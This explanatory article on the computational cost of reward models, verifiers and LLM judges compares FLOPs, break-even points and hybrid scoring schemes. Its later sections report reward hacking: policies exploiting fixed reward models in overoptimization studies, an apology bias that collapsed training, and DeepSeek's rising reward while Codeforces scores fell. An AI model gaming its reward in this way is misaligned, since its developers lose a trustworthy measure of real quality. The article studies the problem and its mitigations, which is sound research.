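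By this count, reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, but writing takes far longer. A chip can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. When a model writes, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to load the model's weights from memory each time. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, that means moving 64 gigabytes per token. Servers write many texts at once so that each load of the weights is shared among them, but writing is still much slower than reading.

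In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that can either name the better of two answers with its first token or write an analysis before its verdict. A one-token verdict took 0.12 seconds, while a verdict with analysis took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long.

The table applies the FLOP rule to a 625-token solution, plus a 1,920-token critique for scorers that write one. It doesn't count the tokens in the prompt's instructions.

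| Scorer | Trained to score? | Writes a critique? | FLOPs per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reward model | Yes | No | 1.9 trillion |
| 7B PRM | Yes | No | 8.8 trillion |
| 8B judge, verdict only | No | No | 10 trillion |
| 8B judge | No | Yes | 41 trillion |
| 72B PRM | Yes | No | 90 trillion |
| 32B judge | No | Yes | 163 trillion |
| 32B generative verifier | Yes | Yes | 163 trillion |

The last two rows are identical because the models have the same size and write the same amount. The 72-billion-parameter PRM writes nothing, yet it takes more than twice as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter judge with its critique. (The judge would still be slower.)

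Repeated critiques multiply the computation each verdict takes. The generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of 32 written checks for each solution, so it generated 32 times as much text as a single check would need. A discriminative reward model can't use extra computation in this way, because it gives the same text the same score every time.

### A small verifier against long critiques

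Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested the effect of these differences when solving and checking share one compute budget. They trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems from NuminaMath. Ten language models each wrote a solution to every problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers dropped problems that all the models got right or all got wrong. They trained the verifier in a single pass over 11,420 groups of answers on four Nvidia A100 chips, using a Bradley-Terry loss that compared every right answer in a group with every wrong one.

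The rival was Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters that reasons at length before each verdict. Both verifiers judged solutions to AIME 2025 problems by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These are the average costs for 32 solutions to one problem:

| Task | FLOPs | Time on one Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the small verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
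| One Heimdall critique of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | Not reported |
| Two Heimdall critiques of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

One round of critiques took about 76 times as many FLOPs as the small verifier. Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters, so the longer text it processes accounts for a factor of only about 3.6. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that wrote nothing would therefore still use about 44% as much computation as sampling the solutions. The gap in time is far larger, about 2,000 to one with two critiques per solution, because writing critiques is slow.

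The small verifier was not good enough to choose solutions by itself. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per question.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Small verifier alone | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote and verifier combined | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

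Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so each additional wrong solution gives the verifier another chance to badly overrate one. Combining the verifier's scores with the majority vote limits the effect of these mistakes. On AIME 2025, the combined method beat majority voting by 2.5 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Montgomery and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random draws of solutions, which removes luck in the sampling but not in the choice of problems. But the combined method also led on the other three benchmarks, so the gain is probably real, if small.

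### How to combine votes and scores

The combination rule groups the solutions by final answer. If n solutions out of N give answer a, and their average verifier score is r, then

Score of a = r − α × ln N / (n + 1)

The second term penalizes answers with little support, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Only the average score matters when α is 0, and the rule becomes majority voting when α is very large. Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5, which worked well on separate validation problems.

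Suppose 32 solutions to Tim's cable bill problem give three different answers, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| $34 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| $30 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

Majority voting would return $42, and best-of-N would return $30 because of one mistaken score. The combined rule returns $34, the correct answer.

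Shi and Jin (2025) introduce the rule in *Heimdall* and call it pessimistic verification. They treat each answer as a slot machine with an unknown payout. An answer with few solutions is like a machine tried only once or twice, so its average is unreliable and the rule marks it down. When Heimdall writes M critiques per solution, the penalty becomes α × ln(NM) / (nM + 1), which shrinks as M grows. They set α to 0.1, which gives the stronger verifier more influence.

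### When do the critiques become worth it?

At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per problem, the small verifier combined with the vote beat Heimdall by 6.1 points on AIME 2025, and at 10¹⁶ it led by 2.5. Heimdall overtook it at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, using two critiques per solution, its most efficient setting. That much compute is enough for about 34 solutions with the small verifier, or eight or nine with two Heimdall critiques each. With one critique per solution, Heimdall didn't overtake the small verifier at any number of solutions up to 128.

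When budgets were measured in time, the small verifier was ahead of Heimdall up to 22.5 minutes per problem on one chip. The paper's headline lead of 15.3 points comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is enough for 16 solutions with the small verifier but only about two with Heimdall's critiques, and often neither of the two is correct. With about two more minutes, Heimdall could check four solutions, and the lead fell to 2.8 points.

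Critiques become more useful than additional solutions only after many solutions have been sampled. The first few dozen solutions often add new right answers, but most later ones repeat answers the system already has, so choosing the right answer matters more than generating more solutions. The exact crossover point would change with a different solver, a smaller generative verifier or shorter critiques.

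### What Heimdall's long critiques achieve

Shi and Jin at ByteDance trained the verifier Heimdall with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a right verdict on a solution and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier can judge those by guessing how hard the problem is.

During training, Heimdall's critiques grew longer and its accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. The prompted reasoning model o1-mini scored 80.9% on the same solutions. Voting over many critiques raised Heimdall's accuracy to 97.5%. The researchers used AIME 2024 to pick the best version of the model, so the 96.0% it reached with voting on AIME 2025 is a fairer figure. Heimdall was trained only on problems with final answers, but it also judged nine out of ten olympiad proofs correctly, though ten proofs are too few for a reliable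 estimate.

Heimdall then helped choose among 256 solutions per AIME 2025 problem. Majority voting levelled off at 70%, while pessimistic verification with 64 critiques of each solution reached 83.3%, or four more problems. This took 16,384 critiques per problem. Based on the average computation that Montgomery and colleagues measured, the whole process used about 100 times as much computation as sampling the 256 solutions and taking a vote.

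Some of the improvement could not have come from voting. Four problems each had only one correct solution among the 256, and Heimdall identified it for one of them. The other three needed spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model Shi and Jin started from when they trained Heimdall.

### Counting critiques as extra solutions

Singhi and colleagues give a simple formula for this trade-off when the same model, or two of equal size, solves and checks. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques of each, and λ the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

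C = S × (1 + λV)

If each of 16 solutions gets eight critiques, and each critique is twice as long as a solution, the same computation would generate 16 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 272 solutions for a vote. Only 16/272 of the computation goes to solving the problem, and the rest goes to critiques.

The formula also works for models of different sizes if λ is the ratio of computation instead of length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier of Montgomery and colleagues, λ is about 0.02, so 32 scored solutions take as much computation as 32.7 unscored ones. With a single Heimdall critique per solution, λ is about 1.55, and 32 scored solutions take as much computation as 81.6 unscored ones.

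Earlier papers had usually compared methods with the same number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that, by this measure, a generative verifier with 32 critiques per solution needed a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting. But with λ at 2, each of those solutions takes 65 units of computation, so the verifier used 16 times as much computation as majority voting. Choosing a better number of critiques for each budget lowered this to eight times.

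Their main results are below. The multiples compare the computation with that of majority voting.

| Solver and benchmark | Verifier | To match voting | For the largest reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Llama 70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
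| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted | Not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The pattern is the same in every row, but the individual gains are uncertain. The tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, so a gain of 2.5% on GPQA amounts to fewer than two questions. The verifier also chose the solution without using a vote. Pessimistic verification might have matched voting with less computation.

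The fine-tuned verifier's advantage over voting was largest on the hardest problems in MATH, where voting is weakest, with a relative improvement of up to 30%.

Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions rises in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the computation budget, and the best number of critiques per solution rises in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the computation, a developer using their Llama model would do best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and generate about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

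### Training can reduce the number of critiques

Training affects computation indirectly, by changing how many critiques a verifier needs. Singhi and colleagues compared two verifiers based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one given only a prompt with two examples and the other fine-tuned on critiques written by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy, even though its critiques were allowed to be twice as long. Single critiques from the prompted verifier were unreliable, so many had to be averaged to get a useful result.

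*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a verifier that proposes possible errors in a solution, then checks whether each one is real. After training, it caught 58% of the wrong solutions with a little over a quarter of the computation it used before training.

These savings may be smaller for stronger judges. The Llama model dates from 2024 and was a poor judge without training, while the best prompted reasoning models already judge maths well. Training can also increase the computation per verdict, as it did with Heimdall, whose critiques grew longer as its accuracy rose.

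### Critiques only for doubtful cases

A system can also save computation by asking for a critique only when a cheap score looks unreliable. If the system sends a share f of the cases to the expensive judge, then

average cost = cheap verdict + f × expensive verdict

With the 7-billion-parameter PRM and the 32-billion-parameter judge from the first table, and 43% of cases going to the judge, a verdict takes an average of 8.8 + 0.43 × 163, or about 79 trillion FLOPs. This is roughly half the computation of using the judge for every case.

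Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1 as the prompted judge. The reward model estimates how much each pair of answers differs from its training data, and the system sends the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1. RewardBench, in the table, is an older and easier benchmark than RewardBench 2.

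| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | Time | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, maths only | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 68.0% | 59.5% | 518 s |
| 42.5% or 44.1% | 91.6% | 609 s | 81.9% | 83.5% | 3,007 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 88.1% | 95.7% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, the system kept most of the judge's advantage while taking a little over half as long. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge gave only 89.1%, so the uncertainty estimate helps. But on the maths questions in RM-Bench, sending less than half the pairs to the judge lost 12 points compared with sending them all.

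The reward model in this test was weak, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs. Skywork's Llama-based model of the same size was trained on a far larger set and scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, higher than DeepSeek-R1 scored when it judged every pair. In that case, training on more data beforehand removes most of the computation needed for each verdict.

Wu and colleagues use the same reward model for one-token verdicts and written analyses. It gives the verdict first and writes an analysis only if the probabilities of the two answers are close and too much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. The analysis starts from the same prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the answers again. Across three benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of always writing an analysis (84.3% against 84.2%) and used 22.5% fewer tokens on average.

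The saving was smaller on harder questions. It was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where the model was seldom confident enough to stop at its quick verdict. JudgeBench's questions are also much closer to the reasoning tasks where accuracy matters most. Writing an analysis didn't always help. On JudgeBench, it corrected a wrong quick verdict in 25.7% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 18.1%. A perfect choice between the two modes would have scored 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the actual system, so better ways of deciding when to write an analysis could help more than longer analyses.

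*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sampling as well as judging. It starts with two solutions, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter judge scores each one. Sampling stops if at least 60% of the solutions agree and the judge's score is high. Otherwise the system samples more, up to eight, and a 14-billion-parameter judge examines the best four. On five sets of maths and logic problems, CoBa was 85.1% accurate, the same as a vote over 16 solutions, with 58.9% less computation. But a vote over eight solutions reached 84.5%, and CoBa used only 18% less computation than that. A rule that stopped sampling early without any judge reached 83.5% with about half of CoBa's computation. Much of the saving therefore comes from sampling fewer solutions rather than from reducing the computation used for judging.

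### Judging solutions together

Putting several solutions in the same prompt also reduces computation. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 128 solutions per problem, written and judged by GPT-OSS-20B. Judging solutions in groups matched the best accuracy of the strongest alternative with 18% less computation. Grouping requires fewer model calls and lets the model compare solutions directly.

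Using more computation to average over more verdicts removed random variation in the scores, but the model's consistent ranking mistakes levelled off without disappearing.

### Reusing the solver's own computation

A verifier can judge a solution from the internal states a language model produces while writing it, without reading the text. These states are long lists of numbers that represent what the model has processed so far. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) save the states at the end of each step and train a scorer with only 2 million parameters to rank solutions from them. The training labels come from checking final answers.

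For a solution with nine steps, the FLOP rule gives 2 × 2 million × 9, or 36 million FLOPs. A 7-billion-parameter PRM needs about 240,000 times as many to read an average solution, which fits the paper's estimate of five orders of magnitude. The tiny scorer was almost as good as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at choosing among eight solutions to GSM8K problems, but it was behind on harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

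The internal states contain information that is hard for a small model to get from the text. With solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the scorer chose correctly on 86.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 82.2% for a model of similar size that read the text. Like self-certainty, the method is hard to use with models available only through an API. Li and Zhu also trained a separate scorer for each solver.

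Replacing a PRM with a scorer that needs almost no computation saves a larger share of the total when the solver is small. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM reads solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, checking takes about four times as much computation as solving, so the replacement would cut the total by about 80%. In the tests by Montgomery and colleagues, where a 32-billion-parameter model wrote long solutions and a small verifier read only the final write-ups, it would cut the total by at most 2%.

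## When does training a reward model pay for itself?

A trained reward model pays for itself once replacing judge verdicts has saved as much as the model cost to build. If a judge labelled the training data, the model must replace slightly more than one verdict per label. For ActPRM, the break-even point is about 0.8 million verdicts, or roughly 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Human labels can raise the break-even point above 100 million verdicts, while using a free open reward model brings it close to zero. These estimates assume that the reward model stays accurate, which often isn't true in reinforcement learning.

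### The break-even formula

Let F be the fixed cost of the reward model, c_R its cost per verdict, and c_J the judge's cost per verdict. The judge costs n × c_J for n verdicts, and the reward model costs F + n × c_R. The two are equal when

n = F / (c_J − c_R)

If building the reward model costs $1,000 and each verdict is 0.2 cents cheaper than the judge's, the break-even point is 500,000 verdicts.

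There is no break-even point if the trained model costs as much per verdict as the judge. This is true of a generative verifier that is as large as the judge and writes as much. Training such a verifier can be worthwhile only if it becomes more accurate or needs fewer critiques.

### A worked example: ActPRM

Duan and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point for ActPRM, but their statistics are enough for a rough estimate, using the earlier rule of two FLOPs per parameter for each token. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, because training also requires calculating how to change each weight.

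| Part of the fixed cost | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the 32B judge | 624,000 × 1.63 × 10¹⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁰ |
| Screening solutions with the 7B PRM | 1.06 million × 8.8 × 10¹² | 0.09 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the PRM, one pass | 624,000 × 2.6 × 10¹³ | 0.16 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | | 1.27 × 10²⁰ |

Once trained, the PRM takes 8.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per verdict and the judge takes 1.63 × 10¹⁴, so

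n = 1.27 × 10²⁰ / (1.63 × 10¹⁴ − 0.09 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 826,000

A reinforcement learning run with 1,024 problems per step and eight solutions to each needs 8,192 verdicts per step, so it would pass the break-even point at step 101.

The break-even point is close to the number of labels because each label is a judge verdict. Making the PRM smaller would hardly change it, since the PRM already uses only about 5% as much computation per verdict as the judge. Using fewer labels lowers it much more. ActPRM reached 67.3 on ProcessBench with about 50,000 labels, when its break-even point was only about 67,000 verdicts, or just over eight steps. The remaining labels raised the score by 7.7 points and the break-even point by about 760,000 verdicts. PRMs with very different ProcessBench scores did equally well at choosing among finished solutions, so for that use the extra labels might never save as much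 computation as they took to produce.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation leaves out the cost of generating the solutions. Duan and colleagues generated the million solutions in the second stage with models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Using only the smaller model would add 8% to the fixed cost, while using only the larger one would add about 76% and move the break-even point to 1.45 million verdicts.

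Unsuccessful experiments also use compute. Duan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds on the first 100,000 solutions. These trials could share the same labels, but the training might have increased the total compute by as much as a quarter. A count of FLOPs also leaves out staff time, which can easily be the largest expense.

The judge was also more accurate, with a score of 81.6 on ProcessBench compared with ActPRM's 75.0. If the reward model makes e more errors per verdict than the judge, and each error costs v, the formula becomes

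n = F / (c_J − c_R − e × v)

Suppose the reward model saves 0.19 cents per verdict but makes three more mistakes per hundred verdicts than the training-free judge. If a mistake costs more than about 6 cents, the judge is cheaper at any volume. A wrong verdict on a homework exercise might cost nothing, but one on an engineering calculation could cost far more than 6 cents.

In reinforcement learning, the value of a more accurate scorer is harder to estimate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* found that training tolerated many grading errors, and the survey by Liu and colleagues cites experiments in which a moderately accurate reward model trained a better language model than a more accurate one did. This may be partly because a reward model that gives nearly the same score to every attempt provides little training signal, even if it ranks the attempts correctly.

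### The same calculation in dollars

Language model prices vary widely, so the table uses two assumed rates, $1 and $10 per million tokens the judge writes. Chip time costs $2 an hour, the rate that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes for an Nvidia H800. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, ActPRM's training and screening would take about 18 chip-hours, or $36. The labels would cost about $1,200 at $1 per million tokens.

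| Fixed cost | Break-even at $1 per million tokens | Break-even at $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ActPRM's labels and training | 650,000 verdicts | 630,000 verdicts |
| The same, plus $15,000 of staff time | 8.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Human labels for 75,000 solutions ($270,000) | 140 million | 14 million |

The token price hardly matters in the first row because it applies to both the labels and the verdicts they replace. It matters a great deal in the other two rows, where most of the fixed cost is human work and an expensive judge makes that cost easier to recover.

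The human-label figure uses the earlier rough estimate for PRM800K. Even at the higher token price, the break-even point is more than twice the 5.3 million outputs that DeepSeek sampled to train R1-Zero. The resulting PRM would probably also be less accurate than ActPRM. Paying people to label every step makes sense mainly where no judge is good enough.

Liu and colleagues collected published figures for the cost of building training data. The table converts chip time to dollars at $2 an hour for every type of chip, and assumes that each verdict replaces one that would have cost 0.19 cents. It leaves out the cost of training.

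| Reward model | Use | Reported data cost | Approximate price | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VersaPRM | Steps in many subjects | Under $100 | Under $100 | Under 53,000 |
| Reward-SQL | Database queries | 72 chip-hours | $144 | 75,000 |
| Athena | Problems with images | 80 chip-hours | $160 | 84,000 |
| HRM | Reasoning steps | 2,457 chip-hours | $4,914 | 2.6 million |
| StepWiser | Reasoning steps | 2,688 chip-hours | $5,376 | 2.8 million |

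The tree search that created HRM's training data took about 20 times as long as the training itself, which used 120 chip-hours. A developer who counted only the training would underestimate the break-even point by a factor of about 20. Liu and colleagues found that many papers don't report their costs, so the figures aren't a representative sample.

### The choice of judge matters

ActPRM looks economical next to a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes long critiques. Against cheaper scorers, the same fixed cost takes much longer to recover.

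| Scorer that the PRM replaces | FLOPs per verdict | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 32B judge with a critique | 163 trillion | 0.83 million verdicts |
| 8B judge with a critique | 41 trillion | 4.0 million |
| 8B judge, verdict only | 10 trillion | 100 million |
| Majority voting | Almost none | Never |

The cheaper judges are usually less accurate, so a developer might still prefer the PRM for its accuracy. The developer should then compare its accuracy directly with that of the cheaper judges, especially majority voting, which often does as well as the PRM.

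### Low volume, free models and new subjects

Evaluating 500 benchmark problems with best-of-16 takes 8,000 verdicts, about 1% of ActPRM's break-even point, so a prompted judge is clearly cheaper for a single evaluation. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day with best-of-16 would reach the break-even point in 52 days, if the reward model remained useful that long.

For common tasks, a developer may not have to train a reward model. Duan and colleagues released ActPRM's weights, data and code, so others can use it at almost no fixed cost and save about 95% of the judge's computation from the first verdict. They only have to check that it works on the new task and with the model that writes the solutions.

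That check is necessary because reward models can lose accuracy when the text changes. In a test described by Liu and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar material to 70.3% with translated prompts and 65.7% with some words in the answers replaced at random. Changing the model that writes the answers can have a similar effect, since Llama models tend to use fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models.

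Moving to a new subject can cause larger problems. A PRM trained on maths worked reasonably well on physics and chemistry but much less well on psychology and history. VersaPRM addresses this with generated training data in several subjects, including law, philosophy and biology, which cost less than $100. New labels can therefore be cheap if a language model can supply them. If they must come from human experts, the break-even point is likely to be in the millions.

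### When the judge is too slow

In a training run, the judge may cause delays before it becomes too expensive. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for 198 hours. The run had 10,400 steps, so each step took about 69 seconds on average. Each step produced an average of one output per chip.

In tests by Montgomery and colleagues, Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, took about 54 seconds per critique on one Nvidia H100, while the small discriminative verifier took about 0.05 seconds per solution. If DeepSeek had needed critiques like Heimdall's and run them on the same chips, the training would have taken almost 80% longer. At $2 per chip-hour, the critiques would have added about $158,000 to the run's $202,000 cost.

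Shorter critiques of 1,920 tokens each would reduce the cost to only about $10,000 for 5.3 million critiques, at $1 per million tokens. But R1-Zero's solutions were much longer than those in Duan and colleagues' data, so a judge would probably have had to write more. A developer can also judge one batch on separate chips while the model generates the next, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

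### Training against a fixed scorer

The break-even formula assumes that the reward model stays equally accurate however many outputs it scores. Reward hacking undermines this assumption when the policy (the model in training) learns from a fixed reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this effect.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, because human labels would have been too expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. It then optimised a language model against each smaller one, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. At first, both scores rose. Later, the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

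Two formulas describe the gold score R:

Best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model.

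For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold score R peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, R is 0.99 with 16 samples and peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400. With 60,000 samples, R falls to 1.16, so the extra computation produces a worse result.

Random errors alone don't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

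Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality, 80% of the gain in the reward model's score is real. Optimising harder would still improve quality, but by less than the score rises. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that other kinds of error must be involved. One possibility is that the reward model makes consistent mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

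More training data made the smaller reward models harder to exploit, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score at the same distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

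Prompted judges can also be exploited. Liu and colleagues describe tests in which an evaluator's scores kept rising while output quality fell.

### How much do more labels help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

Achievable gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

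M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If K is smaller than ln M, the policy could safely move further from the original model. If K is larger, the data don't support that much optimisation, and the extra movement risks reward hacking.

Because of the logarithm, later labels add much less than the first ones. If K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by 12%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by another 10%. Doubling the gain achievable with 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons.

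Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for a simplified model in which the true qualities of the answers follow a normal distribution. They also tested the formula by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Results could differ with human labels, since people disagree in ways that a single reward model doesn't.

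The proof also assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of which answers are good, so it doesn't apply when a developer collects new labels on the policy's latest outputs. Even if buying a million labels before training is a poor investment, buying them in smaller batches as the policy changes could be a better one.

### What renewal costs

If each renewal costs U and the reward model gives m verdicts before the next one, the effective cost per verdict is

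c_R + U / m

At each renewal, keeping the reward model is cheaper than switching to the judge if m is greater than U / (c_J − c_R).

With ActPRM's figures, producing 50,000 new labels and training on them takes 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the reward model saves that much computation after about 61,000 verdicts. In the example run, with 8,192 verdicts per step, this takes between seven and eight steps. Renewing the reward model saves computation as long as the judge labels fewer than about four in five of the policy's outputs. Above that share, it would be simpler to let the judge score everything.

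Reward hacking can begin early. The supervised PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues compared with uPRM failed within 50 steps of training 7-billion-parameter models. If a developer renewed the reward model every 30 steps in the example run, it would give about 246,000 verdicts between renewals, which would save enough computation to produce up to 200,000 new labels with a prompted judge each time. The judge's computation is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to renewal. Human labels would be far more expensive, and even automatic renewal needs staff to check that the new reward model is better than the old one.

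Developers also have to notice when the reward model needs renewing. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements between scorers, and outputs that earn unusually high rewards but fail an independent check. The reward model also needs its own memory and chips during training, which can slow the whole system even if the model is small.

### Updating the scorer during training

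Several methods from 2026 update the scorer continuously instead of replacing it at intervals. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a fixed reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. In response, the policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper's proposed method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes.

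*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) deals with a similar problem in training a generative reward model. A second model scores the reward model's critiques, but those critiques change during training. In each round, the system updates the second model on one part of the data, then uses it to score the rest.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model is trained on groups of answers sampled from the current policy. The method is self-supervised and needs no new labels. This makes updating the reward model much cheaper, but it also removes an outside check. If the reward model already gives higher scores to apologies, training it on its own scores could strengthen that bias. A small set of fresh labels from people or an answer key would help detect this.

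### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a large volume of verdicts isn't enough to justify a reward model. R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs were more than six times ActPRM's break-even point, but DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking and because retraining them would have added cost and complicated the training system.

DeepSeek also saw reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model. It tried to prevent biases by varying the order of the answers during labelling, dropping pairs with similar scores and balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. But when it trained a policy with this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, fell. The reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, so its scores may have been a poor measure of reasoning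 ability.

These reasons apply most strongly where a program can check the answers instead. A developer training a model to write proofs or reports usually has to choose between a reward model and a judge.

### What laboratories use in 2026

DeepSeek has since stopped using conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using programs and test cases where they work, and a generative reward model with rubrics for everything else. DeepSeek uses the policy itself as this reward model, training it both to solve tasks and to judge solutions, and reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

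This arrangement needs no separate reward model, and the judge improves along with the policy. But each verdict takes a lot of computation because a large model has to write an analysis. DeepSeek surely needs enough verdicts to recover the cost of building a small reward model, so its choice suggests that accuracy and upkeep mattered more to it than the computation per verdict. A policy that judges its own work may also miss the same mistakes it makes when solving the task.

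The Chinese company StepFun uses a wider mix of scorers. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), programs check logic, code and whether the model followed instructions, while a model checks science and maths answers. In a test with 450 steps of reinforcement learning, using a model to check answers gave results 2.0% better on average than using a program that compares them. One likely advantage is that a model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

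For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun still trains a generative reward model on curated preference pairs. The model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and its loss is similar to the Bradley-Terry loss. Separate rules give zero reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, which blocks some obvious ways of exploiting the reward model. For research reports, a judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

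Both companies score with programs wherever they can. For the harder tasks, they have chosen scorers that write text, although a discriminative reward model would be cheaper to run at their scale. Two companies are too few to show what the whole industry does.
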